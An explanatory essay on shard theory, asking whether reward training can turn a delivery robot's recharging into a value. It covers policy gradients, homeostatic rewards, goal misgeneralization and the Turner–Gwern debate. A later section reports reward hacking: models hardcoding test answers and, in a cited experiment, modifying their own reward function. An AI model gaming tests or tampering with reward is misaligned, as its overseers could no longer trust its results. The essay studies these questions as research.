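# How reinforced self-maintenance could become a value: the shard-theory account and its critics

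## The claim and the terms it uses

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how learning from reward shapes what an agent comes to seek. Two AI alignment researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, set it out in 2022 as an account of human values, and other writers have applied it to artificial agents. One application concerns self-maintenance, meaning behaviour that keeps an agent able to act, such as recharging a battery or avoiding damage. Suppose a company trains a robot to deliver parcels, and the robot learns to recharge before it sets out. The company later stops sending parcels, but the robot still drives to its charger whenever its battery runs low. What would justify saying that the robot values being charged?

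The robot's continued charging is some evidence that it values charging, since charging no longer serves its original purpose. But a simple reflex would persist too, and few people would say that a reflex values anything. To judge the onlooker's claim, we need to know what training does to the robot and what the onlooker means by "value".

### Reward, policy and advantage

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its actions. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard definitions in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. A *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each state, and learning changes those probabilities. An *episode* is a self-contained run, such as a single game. The *return* is the sum of the rewards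 that follow a given moment, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward counts for 95 per cent as much as the same reward one step earlier.

The textbook also uses the word "value", in a technical sense that has nothing to do with valuing things. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return an agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the average return if it takes that action first and keeps to its policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is the difference between them, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

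A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes an action's advantage as how much better it is than the average action in that state under the same policy. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Sutton and Barto say, informally, that the agent's goal is to maximise the total reward it receives. Turner rejects this description in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In one of his examples, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network, making it more likely to recognise and grab trash, because the robot was probably processing the trash at the time. The robot doesn't need to represent the button or want someone to press it for this to happen. Turner later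 restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not learn a model of the world to plan with. How far his point extends beyond these methods is disputed. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, records that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Part of the trouble is that the word "reward" is used in two senses. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward: it should supply a signal for updating the agent, and it should also be something the agent tries to achieve. The shard-theory argument requires only the updating signal. In that sense, reward is a number that training uses to change the agent, and it is distinct from what the agent wants, if it wants anything.

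### The delivery robot

The parcel robot and its numbers are invented. The example is based on a robot in Sutton and Barto's chapter that collects empty cans in an office. That robot's battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to base to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs out and someone has to rescue it.

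The delivery robot is simpler. Its battery is either high or low when an episode begins, and the robot can either recharge or attempt a delivery. A delivery attempt ends the episode whether or not it succeeds, and success gives a reward of 1. Recharging takes one step, always works and gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.95 per step.

| Battery | Action | What happens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
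| High | Attempt delivery | Succeeds with probability 0.9; episode ends | 0.9 |
| High | Recharge | One step passes; battery stays high | 0.855 |
| Low | Attempt delivery | Succeeds with probability 0.2; episode ends | 0.2 |
| Low | Recharge | One step passes; battery becomes high | 0.855 |

The figures for recharging assume that the robot attempts its delivery straight afterwards, so the expected return is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. (Sutton and Barto do not let their robot recharge on a high battery, since that would always be foolish. The delivery robot can, but its expected return is slightly lower when it does.) Suppose an untrained robot always attempts the delivery when its battery is high, and chooses between its two actions with equal probability when it is low. The low-battery state is then worth 0.5275, halfway between 0.2 for attempting the delivery and 0.855 for recharging. Recharging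 has an advantage of about +0.33 and attempting the delivery an advantage of about −0.33, so a policy-gradient update makes the robot more likely to recharge when its battery is low.

Recharging benefits the delivery robot only through the delivery that follows. The can collector is penalized for running flat, but the delivery robot's charge level never directly affects its reward. In this reward scheme, recharging is therefore a *means*, something worth doing for the sake of something else, and successful delivery is the *end*, worth having for itself. A reward scheme can also make recharging the end. Lecture notes from the University of Auckland describe a robot that receives a reward of 100 for connecting to its charger and 0 for everything else.

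Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only the end. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces, for example, might find ways to capture them even if that loses the game. The delivery robot's designer followed this advice, which leaves open whether the trained robot could come to seek the charger for its own sake, even though reaching it never earned reward. The reward scheme doesn't settle this, because in the scheme "means" and "end" describe what earns reward, while in the robot they describe how its learned computations work. Robots that get the same rewards could differ in how those computations are arranged. Similarly, rewarding the Auckland robot for docking does not guarantee that the trained robot seeks docking.

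### Shards, contexts and values

Turner and Pope call a set of computations that reward builds inside an agent a *shard* if the computations stem from similar past rewards, become active in particular contexts, and influence decisions when active. In their example, a baby tastes juice, and the sugar activates its reward circuitry, which strengthens the computations that got the juice to its mouth. After enough repetitions, the baby has a "juice-shard", a collection of influences that steer it towards juice when juice is around. A *subshard* is one component of the collection, such as a disposition to grab a pouch that is right in front of the baby.

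David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview that covers artificial networks as well as brains, uses "subshard" slightly differently, for a simple shard that can chain together with others into a larger one. His example is a baby that likes lollipops and has a circuit for reaching towards red discs. On either usage, a shard can be very simple. Udell counts a circuit that detects one kind of input and produces a fixed sequence of movements, but he also describes shards that can plan and bargain with one another. Saying that the delivery robot has a "recharging shard" therefore doesn't specify whether it has a reflex or something more like a plan. The definition also doesn't include a procedure for finding a shard in a trained network, which makes it hard to check for one by examining the network's internals.

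*Context* also has a special meaning here. It refers to the inputs that reach a circuit inside the agent, not the situation outside. The *shard theory* topic page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the discussion, accordingly describes a reinforced shard as more likely to trigger again on similar "cognitive inputs". For the delivery robot, the context for recharging is the gauge's reading rather than the battery's actual charge. If the gauge sticks at "low", the recharging circuit receives its usual trigger even when the battery is full, and if it sticks at "high", the battery can run flat without triggering the circuit.

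Turner and Pope then use *value* for any contextual influence on decision-making. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates this with friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke, and this influences later decisions. Most people would call friendship a value, but the definition is much broader. Turner and Pope admit that it makes a liking for donuts a value. By this definition, the delivery robot would also have a value as soon as a low gauge reading inclined it towards the charger. A value in this weak sense can be called a "contextual value".

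Other writers require more of a value. Rigoli (2021) uses Bayesian inference to explain human values, and proposes that the brain works out which rules serve its basic values across many contexts. He proposes that these rules become "ultimate values", which drive behaviour whatever the context, and so are close to the opposite of contextual values. Pope himself gave a richer description when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023). He said people have values in two ways: their values bias which plans occur to them, and they also prefer some plans to others when they compare them. Filan objected that many of the plans that occur to him are just things he has done before or finds easy, which doesn't seem to have much to do with values. Pope answered that the things people call values differ from the rest of their planning mainly in being the parts that they and the people around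 them endorse.

The wider literature does not settle what a value is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

### Three steps and a further question

Applied to the delivery robot, the shard-theory account makes three claims:

1. Reward for successful deliveries strengthens the computations that led the robot to recharge.
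2. Those computations influence the robot's decisions when particular inputs are present, such as a low reading on the gauge.
3. The influence remains after the deliveries have ended.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole account.

When its battery is low, the robot can either go out or go to the charger, so anything that makes one less likely makes the other more likely. Training might therefore produce a reliable recharger mostly by weakening the computations that sent the robot out, while doing little to the ones that took it to the charger. The robot would recharge just as often, but the claim that training strengthened the computations behind recharging would be wrong. Turner's essay on reward originally said that reward in policy-gradient methods reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022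 he withdrew that statement as not true in general, and wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

The tie to a context can fail because the robot learns a cruder habit, such as recharging at the start of every episode regardless of the gauge. In the invented example, recharging on a high battery would lower the expected return by only 0.045, from 0.9 to 0.855, whereas skipping the charger on a low battery would lower it by 0.655. A robot with this habit would still visit its charger after the last parcel, but the visits would have no connection with being low on power, so "it values being charged" would describe them poorly.

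Finally, persistence depends on how the robot decides to recharge. If it plans each trip to the charger by predicting that there will be a parcel to deliver and that a full battery will help, it should stop recharging once it learns that there are no more parcels. If a low battery reading instead triggers the trip directly, without any prediction, the robot should keep recharging unless further training changes that connection.

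If all three claims are true of a robot, it has a *drive*, a learned tendency to seek or avoid something when the trigger is present. Whether that drive is also a value is a fourth question, and the main objection to the account concerns this question. A robot that docks long after its last delivery may be acting from *habit*, a response that a cue sets off whatever the outcome is now worth. It may be keeping itself ready for deliveries it still expects, in which case charging is still a means. Or it may be seeking charge for its own sake. Because the robot's movements are the same in all three cases, the critic says, they can't show that it values anything.

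Turner and Pope's definition avoids the objection only because it doesn't draw the distinction. All three would be contextual influences on decisions, so all three would count as values. That is a legitimate way to use the word. But the onlooker who said that the robot values being charged probably meant more than that a low reading affects what it does, and a longer record of visits to the charger would not show that the robot values charging in that fuller sense.

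## How reward strengthens recharging

A designer who wants a robot to keep itself charged can reward it only for its task, as with the delivery robot, or reward it for its battery level. Either method can train the robot to recharge reliably. When the parcels stop, however, a robot rewarded only for deliveries gets nothing for charging, while one rewarded for its battery level gets as much as before.

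### Reward for deliveries alone

Suppose the delivery robot's battery is low, and let p be the probability that it recharges. A policy-gradient algorithm doesn't adjust p directly. It adjusts a number θ, the *log-odds* of recharging:

θ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

When the robot is equally likely to recharge and to go out, θ is 0. When it recharges 99 times in 100, θ is about 4.6. After each action, the algorithm changes θ by

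Δθ = α × A(s, a) × d ln π(a | s) / dθ.

Here α is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each change, and A(s, a) is the advantage of the action the robot took. The last factor is the rate at which the log of that action's probability changes with θ. It equals 1 − p if the robot recharged and −p if it attempted the delivery.

For the untrained robot, p is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.3275 for recharging and −0.3275 for attempting the delivery. Recharging gives 0.3275 × 0.5 and attempting the delivery gives −0.3275 × −0.5, both about 0.164. Whichever action it tried, the robot becomes more likely on average to recharge. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such update moves p only from 0.5 to about 0.504.

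Averaging over both actions gives the expected gradient for any value of p:

p(1 − p) × (0.855 − 0.2) = 0.655 × p(1 − p).

Before the learning rate is applied, the average update toward recharging is about 0.164 when the probability of recharging, p, is 0.5, 0.059 when p is 0.9 and 0.006 when p is 0.99. Growth nearly stops once the robot recharges reliably, because the algorithm compares each action's return with the robot's average return. A robot that almost always recharges has an average return close to 0.855 on a low battery, so recharging earns barely more than its average. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot needs roughly 1,650 average updates to go from 0.5 to 0.99, and about 13,800 more to reach 0.999. A long history of rewarded charging therefore doesn't imply a proportionately stronger tendency to charge.

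Late updates also come mostly from the robot's mistakes. When p is 0.99, the robot goes out uncharged in 1 per cent of low-battery episodes, and those episodes supply 99 per cent of the expected gradient. By this stage the algorithm is responding mainly to poor returns from going out, though the arithmetic doesn't identify which of the robot's computations the algorithm changes.

These figures are averages, and returns from single episodes are much noisier. REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, uses the return from each episode. If the untrained robot recharges and then delivers successfully, its return is 0.95, above its average of 0.5275, and recharging becomes more likely. But one delivery in ten fails even on a full battery. The return is then 0, and recharging becomes *less* likely, although it didn't cause the failure. Recharging also becomes less likely when the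 robot skips it and succeeds by luck. This kind of credit assignment favors recharging because better returns follow it over many episodes, without identifying what caused each reward.

Many algorithms reduce this noise by training a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each state. Suppose the critic has learned that a high battery level has a value of 0.9. As soon as the robot finishes charging, the algorithm can use the discounted estimate, 0.855, in place of the return from the delivery, so it can strengthen recharging before the robot has delivered anything. The robot still gets no reward for charging, but the update now uses an estimate that assigns value to a charged battery.

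On a high battery, where recharging first costs the robot 0.045, training weakens it, but only slightly. At even odds the expected gradient is about −0.011, less than a tenth the size of the gradient in favour of recharging on a low battery. (Where the same weights in a network handle both cases, an update for one can also alter the other.)

Reward strengthens recharging on a low battery only because going out uncharged fails so often. If uncharged deliveries succeeded 86 times in 100, going out would be worth 0.86, slightly more than the 0.855 for recharging first, and the same algorithm would train the robot to skip the charger. A task reward strengthens self-maintenance only as far as maintenance increases the expected reward. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, found something similar when they compared real mice with reinforcement-learning agents in a maze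 with a predator. The agents consistently lacked an instinct for self-preservation and readily risked "death" for small gains in efficiency.

### Reward for the battery itself

The other arrangement has its best-known formula in work on animals. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain why food is rewarding to a hungry animal. They describe the body's internal state at time t as a list of quantities, H(t), such as temperature and glucose level. Each quantity i has a current level hᵢ(t) and an ideal level hᵢ*, its *set point*. The distance of the whole state from its set points is

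D(H(t)) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ(t)|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants that shape how quickly the distance grows. Reward is the fall in this distance:

r(t) = D(H(t)) − D(H(t + 1)).

Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive". They mean a quantity computed from the body's present state, whereas so far in this report "drive" has meant a learned tendency.

For a robot with one battery and a set point of 100 per cent, D in the simplest version (n = m = 1) is the number of percentage points missing. Charging from 30 to 100 gives a reward of 70, and losing ten points gives a reward of −10. Keramati and Gutkin set n above m, and both above 1, so that a given amount of food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, D is the square of the shortfall, so ten points of charge give a reward of 1,300 when the battery is at 30 per cent and 300 when it is at 80. *Homeostatic Reinforcement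 Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* points out that any further intake at the set point has a negative reward, because it moves the state away from the ideal.

Recovery earns reward because reward is a change in distance, but Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that discounts future rewards doesn't gain by running itself down to be rewarded for recovering. Suppose the robot loses 90 points of charge now and regains them ten steps later. Without discounting, the loss and the gain cancel, and the robot does as well as if it had stayed full. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the later gain counts for about 54, leaving a net loss of 36. In general, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations.

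Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, took a different route to a reward for internal state. He complained that nearly all earlier work on survival used rewards that designers had made up by hand, with no guarantee that an agent pursuing them would survive. He started instead from the probability of staying alive, and showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can pursue long-run survival if each step's reward is the logarithm of the probability of surviving it. In his test, an agent on a three-by-three grid had a battery that lost one point per step and gained five whenever the agent ate the right object. Yoshida made survival likeliest at a level of 60, so the battery part of the reward was

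−(E − 60)² / 1000,

where E is the battery level. The reward is 0 at 60, and −1.6 at both 20 and 100. An agent that followed this reward well would avoid a full battery as much as a nearly empty one.

Later work has applied the homeostatic approach to harder control problems. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* describes simulated bodies that learn continuous movement using only rewards computed from their own internal state. It would not be surprising if a robot trained this way kept charging after the parcels stopped, because its reward never depended on parcels and would continue without them.

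### The Cyber Rodent

Kenji Doya and his colleagues built the Cyber Rodent, a two-wheeled robot with a camera and a magnetic jaw that latches onto battery packs. In one experiment Doya describes, the robot received reward when it caught a pack and recharged from it. At first it wandered, sending random commands to its wheels. As it came to associate the rewards with the sensory inputs and movements that preceded them, it learned to drive straight to the nearest pack.

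Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, used a policy-gradient method on three physical Cyber Rodents in a six-by-five-metre arena. The robots had fixed rewards for recharging, avoiding collisions and "mating", which meant exchanging software parameters by infrared. They also had *intrinsic* rewards for things such as seeing a battery pack, and the researchers let these evolve. Learning was slow, but after about 130 minutes all three robots were gathering enough packs to keep running. The fixed rewards constrained what the robots learned, and a robot that maximised its intrinsic reward without these constraints only wandered about.

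*Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) reports that 40 generations of simulated evolution produced distinct reward functions for the sight of a battery pack and the sight of another robot. Seeing a pack doesn't charge a battery, but it is a step toward charging, so evolution had attached reward to a means. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* discusses a similar idea for animals, in which the environment supplies no reward and evolution has built in a function that guides learning. A means can therefore acquire reward of its own when the reward scheme changes. This differs from the process proposed for the delivery robot, where the scheme stays fixed and only the policy changes.

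The Cyber Rodent's reward also differed from the homeostatic formula, because it did not depend on how much energy the robot had. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, Elfwing and Doya (2014) gave simulated Cyber Rodents a reward of 1 for each energy source captured, 1 for each successful mating and 0 otherwise. The robots learned from this reward how to reach energy sources, but a small evolved network controlled when they looked for one, using the energy level as one of its inputs. In one population, two types of robot evolved, one spending about 78 per cent of its life foraging and the other about 58 per cent, although both earned the same reward per energy source. How often a robot recharges is therefore a poor guide to how strongly reward has trained it to do so.

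A few of these robots never captured a pack, even late in evolution. They usually got stuck in a corner before they had learned to steer out of it. Reward can strengthen an action only if the agent sometimes takes it, so a policy-gradient algorithm can't reinforce recharging in a robot that never reaches the charger.

### Turner's case against reward as the target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The delivery robot would be one if it preferred raising its reward counter without delivering the parcel to delivering the parcel with the counter switched off. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning generally will not produce agents that care mainly about reward.

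His main argument is that credit assignment strengthens thoughts the agent was already having. When someone goes for pizza with friends after work, the taste of the first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as thoughts about friends, pizza, or the shop being nearby. A person who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be could become more focused on reward, but reward alone doesn't create such thoughts. The delivery robot observes its gauge but not its reward, so its updates can most easily strengthen a connection between the gauge and the charger.

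One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually select agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet produced humans who mostly pursue other things. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

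Another objection is that, according to convergence theorems, some algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems require far more exploration than real agents do. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been. That reply works for a large world but not for the delivery robot, which has only two battery levels and two actions and can easily try everything. Its training may well converge on the best policy. Even so, that policy can consist of two simple rules that don't refer to reward, one to recharge when the gauge reads low and the other to go out when it reads high.

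Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it is less successful as a prediction that reward-seeking won't happen. He accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake and expects generally intelligent agents to care about it to a lesser degree, though he says he holds the model behind this expectation weakly.

### Learned and built-in planners

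Gwern objects that many algorithms do make reward the target, and that even the model-free methods to which Turner restricted his claim can do so. In Gwern's example, a network chooses between two levers, and at first only the left one gives reward. If the network has no inputs or memory, REINFORCE trains it to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so after the reward moves to the right lever. If the network instead has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains through many such switches, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after the next switch and then changes over, even though its weights are frozen. A model-free algorithm can therefore produce a policy that tracks where the reward is.

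Gwern's example is a good reply to anyone who infers from a simple training algorithm that the trained agent must be simple. A delivery robot with such a memory might stop visiting the charger after a run of unrewarded trips, without any further training. But the example doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Pulling the lever that gives reward is the whole task, so the network never has to choose between doing the task and getting the reward. Turner and Gwern partly mean different things by optimizing reward. Gwern's network adapts its choices to get more reward, while Turner asks what an agent would do if getting the reward and doing the task required different actions.

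Planning is a more direct problem for the idea that reward reinforces a drive to recharge. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a model of its world and uses it to work out whether to recharge each time its battery runs low. It may have recharged thousands of times without ever storing a tendency to recharge. Once the model predicts no more parcels, recharging and not recharging are both worth 0.

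Many real planners combine search with learned estimates. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves, but uses a trained network to estimate how good the positions are where it stops looking. Suppose a delivery robot looks only one step ahead and relies on a stored estimate that a high battery is worth 0.9. After the parcels stop, it calculates that going out is worth 0 and recharging 0.855, so it drives to the charger. A robot that looked two steps ahead would see that no delivery follows. In a footnote, Turner suggests that the key factor is probably how much of an agent's computation comes from search at the moment of choosing. This factor also matters for recharging, because the less an agent searches, the more its choices depend on what its network learned from past rewards.

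Planning and stored responses can also turn into each other. Gwern notes that planning takes a lot of computation, so it often makes sense to train a policy to copy the planner's choices with less. On its first thousand trips, a robot might work out that it should recharge, and after that do so automatically. Knowing which algorithm trained an agent is therefore not enough to tell whether it has a stored drive to recharge.

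### What reward hacking shows

Language models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes get high scores in ways their developers did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. Some readers took this as evidence against Turner. He replied in a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, that the term covers two behaviours. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into a program's code. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes the reward. Turner argued that the reward hacking observed up to 2025 was almost entirely specification gaming, which his original essay had not ruled out.

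Suppose a designer rewards a robot when its battery gauge reads high, and the robot learns to heat the gauge until it reads "full". The robot has found an unintended way to earn reward, but its behaviour doesn't show that it cares about reward. It may just have learned to make the gauge read "full".

As direct evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is weaker evidence about the model's motives than about its behaviour, because a model might want reward and still leave the function alone if it has learned that tampering is forbidden or doesn't see the opportunity. Turner says there are no experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering. He also warns against reading too much into a model's written reasoning.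 A model that writes about getting a higher reward may want reward for its own sake, but it may also just mean that it wants to do well, or be repeating a way of talking about AI from its training text.

Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that agents early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. In a 2025 note in the TurnTrout version of his 2022 essay, he concedes that this fails for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did then, partly for this reason and partly because models may come to imitate the reward-seeking AIs described in their training text. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. To make the prediction testable, he asks for a published case in which a trained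 system picks reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The system must not have been instructed or deliberately trained to maximise reward.

Even if that prediction holds, it doesn't settle what the delivery robot comes to seek, because many things coincide with its reward. Suppose half its episodes start on a low battery, and it has learned to recharge in 99 per cent of those and always goes straight out on a high one. A full battery then precedes about 99.9 per cent of its successful deliveries. By Turner's argument about red objects, training that favours success also favours setting out with a full battery. Training doesn't favour charge alone, since a robot that stayed on its charger would get no reward. But it would give the same reward to a robot that charges out of habit, one that treats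 charge as a means and one that treats it as an end, so long as each delivers its parcel.

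## How recharging gets its trigger and spreads to new situations

If a robot charges before every delivery, something must trigger the charging, such as a gauge reading, the sight of a charger or a prediction about the trip ahead. The trigger determines in which other situations the robot will charge, including ones that never arose in training. Turner and Pope explain how triggers form, starting with the baby and its juice.

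### From juice to the charger

At first the baby has little more than reflexes and random movements. When a juice pouch happens to be in front of it, the baby grabs the pouch and drinks, and the reward strengthens whatever connected seeing the pouch to grabbing it. The baby becomes more likely to grab the next pouch in front of it, but a pouch behind the baby has no effect.

Sometimes the baby turns around and sees a juice pouch. It grabs the pouch by reflex, and the reward from the juice strengthens the turn as well as the grab. This happens even if the baby wasn't looking for juice, as long as it turned shortly before getting some.

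Meanwhile, the baby learns to predict its surroundings and forms a rough *world model*, a representation of what is around it and what is likely to happen next. The model can now represent juice in the room while the baby faces the other way. When the baby goes to that juice and drinks it, the reward strengthens a connection between juice in the model and movement towards it. Later, the baby can plan by using its world model to predict the result of an action it is considering. Reward then strengthens the computations that favoured plans leading to juice.

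A robot could go through the same stages with a charger. It might first learn to roll forward when its gauge reads low and a charger is straight ahead, then to turn until a charger comes into view. It could drive to a charger in another room once it had a map of the depot, and favour routes that pass a charger once it had a planner.

Juice rewards the baby directly, whereas charging leads to reward for the delivery robot only through the delivery that follows. By the time the robot can plan, reward may have strengthened computations that favour plans in which a parcel arrives, and those would be enough to send it to the charger whenever charging would help with a delivery. The robot is more likely to develop a separate tendency to favour plans that involve charging if it learned simpler charging responses first and its planner was built on top of them. The juice example doesn't show which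 would happen, because what the baby seeks is almost the same as what rewards it.

### Why the charger and not the reward

Turner and Pope expect the planning baby to seek juice, as its world model represents it, and not the activation of its reward circuitry. Their reason, as in Turner's pizza example, is that the baby's world model represents juice but doesn't yet represent the reward circuitry, so credit assignment has no thought of reward to strengthen.

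Another reason is that once the delivery robot recharges in 99 per cent of low-battery episodes, the average update is tiny. If the robot formed an idea of reward only then, training would do little to strengthen computations that used the idea. A target learned early can therefore prevent a later one from replacing it, even when both would lead to the same actions.

As with Turner's red objects, a tendency to seek a full gauge, the click of the docking latch or the charger's corner of the depot would produce the same trips in training as a tendency to seek the charger itself. None of this therefore singles out the charger as what is being sought.

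### Bidding for plans

An agent with several shards needs a way to choose one course of action. Turner and Pope describe this as *bidding*. When the juice-shard is active, it makes the baby more likely to carry out plans that its world model predicts will lead to juice, and it may make other plans less likely. "Bidding" is a metaphor for that influence and doesn't require a shard to want anything or know about the other shards.

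In a simple version, suppose a planning robot scores each plan by adding 2 if the robot docks and 1.5 if a parcel arrives, with a different set of computations adding each amount. Docking and then delivering a parcel scores 3.5, while delivering it without docking first scores 1.5. If there are no parcels, docking still scores 2 and standing idle scores 0. A planner that treated docking purely as a means to delivering parcels would score both at 0.

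An observer who is free to invent shards and adjust their bids could fit this picture to almost any behaviour. A discussion under *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* suggests a way to make it testable. The researcher first proposes particular shards and the contexts that activate them, then looks for a consistent function from contexts to bids that predicts what the agent does. If there is no such function, that model is wrong, but this would not refute shard theory as a whole, since someone could propose other shards.

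Critics have also complained that shard theory explains little about how crude reflexes develop into shards that plan and negotiate like small rational agents. Turner has agreed that this gap is substantial. For recharging, the early stages are easier to defend than the later ones, since ordinary policy-gradient updates are enough to connect a gauge reading to a movement.

### The evidence for context

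Shard theory also claims that a shard is most active in contexts like those in which reward strengthened it. When Turner and Pope set out the theory, they based this claim on intuition, introspection and observed human behaviour. Defenders cite the experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. A dog or a bright blue painting would not have had that effect. The proposed explanation is that people had previously been rewarded for deference when authority figures were present.

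The example fits shard theory, but it would also fit most other theories of learning. A second essay titled *Shard Theory* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles what psychologists already know from conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make learned values in the brain less dependent on particular contexts.

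Pope has warned against relying on introspection. In his AXRP interview, he said that people who introspect are looking at a product of their learning, not at the learning process. Their reports are still evidence, he said, but nobody should take them literally. By that standard, a person may notice that a craving is strongest in the kitchen and still be wrong about how it came to be strongest there.

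### How a trigger forms from shared features

The delivery robot's policy can show how a response could spread without any planning. So far its log-odds of recharging on a low battery have been a single number. Suppose they are instead a weighted sum:

θ = c + w₁ × (gauge low) + w₂ × (charger in view).

Each feature in brackets is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the constant c always counts. A policy-gradient update changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so the weight of an absent feature doesn't change.

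All the weights start at 0, and the robot has a low gauge and a charger in view. The update worked out earlier for the untrained robot was 0.164 before scaling by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, chosen to make the changes easy to see, c, w₁ and w₂ each rise by 0.164. That one update has the following effects:

| Gauge | Charger in view | Rise in log-odds | New probability of recharging |
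|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Low | No | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| High | Yes | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| High | No | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The response is strongest in the situation where the update took place and weaker in situations that share fewer features with it, as shard theory predicts. The third row shows that the robot has also become more likely to respond to a charger when its battery is full, a situation it has never been in.

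Experience could correct this, but slowly. Charging on a full battery lowers the robot's expected return by only 0.045, so at even odds each update in that situation reduces the log-odds of charging by about 0.02. About fifteen such updates would undo the effect of the single update on a low battery.

The tendency to approach a charger on a full battery can survive any amount of training if that situation never comes up. Suppose a charger is in view whenever the battery is low and never when it is full. The weights w₁ and w₂ then change together and stay equal, so the log-odds for a full battery with a charger in view lie exactly halfway between the log-odds for the two situations the robot does meet. If it recharges 99 per cent of the time with a low battery and a charger in view, and 1 per cent of the time with a full battery and no charger in view, it would approach a charger on a full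 battery half the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because training discourages needless charging so weakly. If the robot meets both training situations equally often, following the average updates forward gives a long-run probability of about 84 per cent.

These results depend on how the policy represents the situation. If it stored a separate number for every combination of gauge and view, an update on one combination would not change the others. The response would also not spread if the policy used a single feature for "gauge low and charger in view". So we can predict little from the claim that a response spreads to *similar* situations until we know which features the agent uses.

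What the robot learns also depends on the credit-assignment rule. In *Shard Theory*, Udell suggests that the brain might use a primitive rule that credits whichever computations differ from those active a moment earlier. Suppose the robot's gauge has read low for several minutes when a charger comes into view. Udell's rule would credit the sight of the charger but not the gauge reading. The robot would then learn to approach chargers largely regardless of whether it needed to recharge.

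### Networks that learned the wrong cue

Experiments have produced responses that spread in this way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play simple video games, then tested them with the rewarded object separated from features that had accompanied it in training. In one game, a simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 trials that counted. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so something else about the network or its training must have made colour the stronger cue.

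Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests is closer to recharging. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward even though it could never use the extra keys. It kept pursuing a means to reward when having more of it no longer helped. The behaviour doesn't show whether the agent sought keys for their own sake or had never learned to stop.

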